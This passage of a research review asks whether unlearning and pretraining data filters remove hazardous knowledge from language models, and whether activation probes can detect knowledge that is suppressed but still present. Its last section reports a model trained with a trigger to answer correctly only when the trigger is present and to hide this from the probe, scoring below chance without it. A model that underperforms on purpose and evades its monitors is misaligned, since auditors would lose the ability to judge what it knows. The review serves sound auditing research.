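Their measure was best at predicting how much examples in the prompt would help. The more scattered a model's activations, the less the examples helped. The correlation was about $-0.5$ across 44 or 45 unlearned models, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in the models' ranking. The examples barely improved most models' answers, so there was also little recovery to predict.

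For two of the other attacks, related measures showed the opposite relationship, with more scatter going with more recovery. Peleg and colleagues suggest that an attack that searches the activations for directions to exploit has more of them to find when the activations are scattered, but they haven't tested this. None of the measures predicted the results of the remaining attack, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. When the researchers left out one model at a time, only the finding about examples in the prompt was both stable and statistically significant.

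An auditor who found scattered activations would therefore need to know which attack to worry about before deciding whether the finding was reassuring. None of the four attacks involved retraining, so the results don't show whether the measure could predict the recovery that Deeb and Roger found.

One result does support the idea that a model's answers can change more than its internal activity. After unlearning by gradient ascent, a Llama 3 model produced nothing that matched the correct answers about Harry Potter, yet $D$ was 0.53, slightly lower than the 0.59 before unlearning. This result doesn't hold for gradient ascent in general, because the same method made the activations clearly more scattered for Star Wars and Shakespeare.

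### Recognising a subject and knowing the facts

A linear probe can detect from a filtered model's internal activity that a text is about the removed subject, even if the model has learned little about that subject. Rathi and Radford used linear probes to detect medical text, and the probes worked almost as well on filtered models as on the unfiltered one, except at separating neurology from infectious disease. For detecting medical text, the gap was wider in small models trained with token filtering, and it closed as the models grew. Separating neurology from infectious disease is still far easier than identifying which drug treats a particular infection, so a model could pass both tests and lack most of the facts.

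Detecting virology in a filtered model's activations with a probe is therefore not evidence that the filter failed. The word "virus" appears in a lot of text that no filter would remove, and a subject could even be easy to recognise because the training data contained nothing about it. An auditor who wants to know what the model could tell someone needs to test for particular facts.

Dingeto's method comes closer to such a test, because all the options for a question usually come from the same subject, so recognising the subject doesn't help to choose between them. General knowledge can still help, for example if the question asks for an enzyme and only one option is an enzyme. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their general knowledge of biology, so some right answers would probably be readable in their activations for this reason alone.

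The fragmentation measure is more prone to confusion between recognition and knowledge, because it compares a named topic with a version without the name. It also seems hard to apply to WMDP, where many questions concern a technique or a property of a virus and have no characters to rename.

### Models whose training data is known

Neither Dingeto nor Peleg and colleagues tested their method on a model trained with filtered data. As examples of ignorance, Dingeto used questions the models happened not to know, and Peleg and colleagues used people who don't exist. This is a serious gap for judging a pretraining filter. Dingeto's method finds nothing whether a model never learned the material or unlearned it, so a low reading could mean that the filter worked, or that the developer trained the model on everything and applied unlearning later.

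The closest published check against known training data is *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which used OLMo 2, a family of models whose full training text is public. Its questions covered facts in that text and news events from after the models' release. The probe predicts from a model's activations whether the model's answer is correct, rather than choosing between options. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 80 to 83% on facts from the training text and 61 to 64% on the later events. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it scored 71 to 78% and about 51%.

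The difference is in the direction an auditor would hope for. But Ye and colleagues kept only news questions that three models had failed on every attempt, so the two sets differ in difficulty as well as in whether the facts were in the training text. News events also aren't much like a filtered subject, because training text with nothing about a recent election still contains a great deal about elections, whereas a strong filter removes most of the surrounding material too.

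Ye and colleagues also looked at people and things whose names appeared only once in the training text. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 54% of the questions about them correctly, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the probe scored 84%. The model's and probe's scores measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure hidden knowledge. The result suggests that a fact can leave a trace after very little exposure, although some of the names may have appeared in other forms that the search missed. If the result holds for hazardous material, a few documents that slip past a filter could be enough to affect a probe's score.

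Peleg and colleagues write that the ideal comparison for a test like theirs would be a model trained from scratch on text that excludes the topic, but that such models are too expensive and inaccessible. Such models already exist for biology. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could study how removing data changes a model's internal activity. These models have 6.9 billion parameters, about as many as the models in both 2026 studies.

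With these models, researchers could put the same questions to two networks that differ mainly in their training data. The wording, names and clues in the options would be identical, so none of these could explain a difference in the readings. This would remove the main weakness of the Harry Potter comparison. It would also give Dingeto's method a baseline from a model that wasn't trained on most of the material, rather than from questions that a model happened to get wrong.

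There should be enough questions for a useful result. The unfiltered model scored 43.2% on the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that remained after screening. If it knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{4} = 0.432,$$

which gives $k \approx 0.24$, or about 210 questions. With that many, luck would shift the accuracy by only about three percentage points either way in a typical sample, while the gap between hidden and unlearned answers in Dingeto's tests was usually around 50. Some of the 210 would be questions that the model answered from clues, but the filtered models could use many of the same clues, so a comparison would reveal them.

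The versions with circuit-breaking would make the test harder. In those built on the unfiltered model, the knowledge is probably still in the weights. If a probe found the answers there but not in the filtered models, it would have distinguished suppressed knowledge from missing knowledge in a case where we can be fairly sure which is which. The probe might well fail, since O'Brien and colleagues used circuit-breaking to try to erase whatever a linear probe could read. It would then give the same result for the unfiltered model with circuit-breaking and the filtered model without it, although unrelated fine-tuning quickly revealed a difference between them.

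Even a probe that succeeded on these models might not work on much larger ones, which could store or hide facts differently.

### Models trained to evade a probe

None of the models in these results had been trained to defeat the probe. Dingeto also tested a model trained to do so. The training taught it to answer correctly when the prompt contained a trigger and wrongly otherwise, and pushed its activations to show no preference for the right option. With the trigger, the model still got 71% of the questions right. Without it, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.34, close to the 0.31 for questions the model didn't know. More complicated probes did no better. Dingeto had previously reported that a probe fixed in advance could still read such a model, but retracted this after finding that the test reused questions from the probe's training.

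A developer might train a model this way to get credit for filtering they hadn't done, though one who filters data honestly has no reason to. An outsider with only the finished weights would see a low exam score and a low probe reading, just as with a filtered model.

The evasion left traces. The activations for the different options became almost identical, which might reveal the tampering to an auditor who had an untampered version for comparison. The model also got only 11% of the questions right without the trigger. Random guessing should score about 25%, so the model must still have been identifying the right option in order to avoid it. That clue would disappear if the developer trained the model to answer at random.
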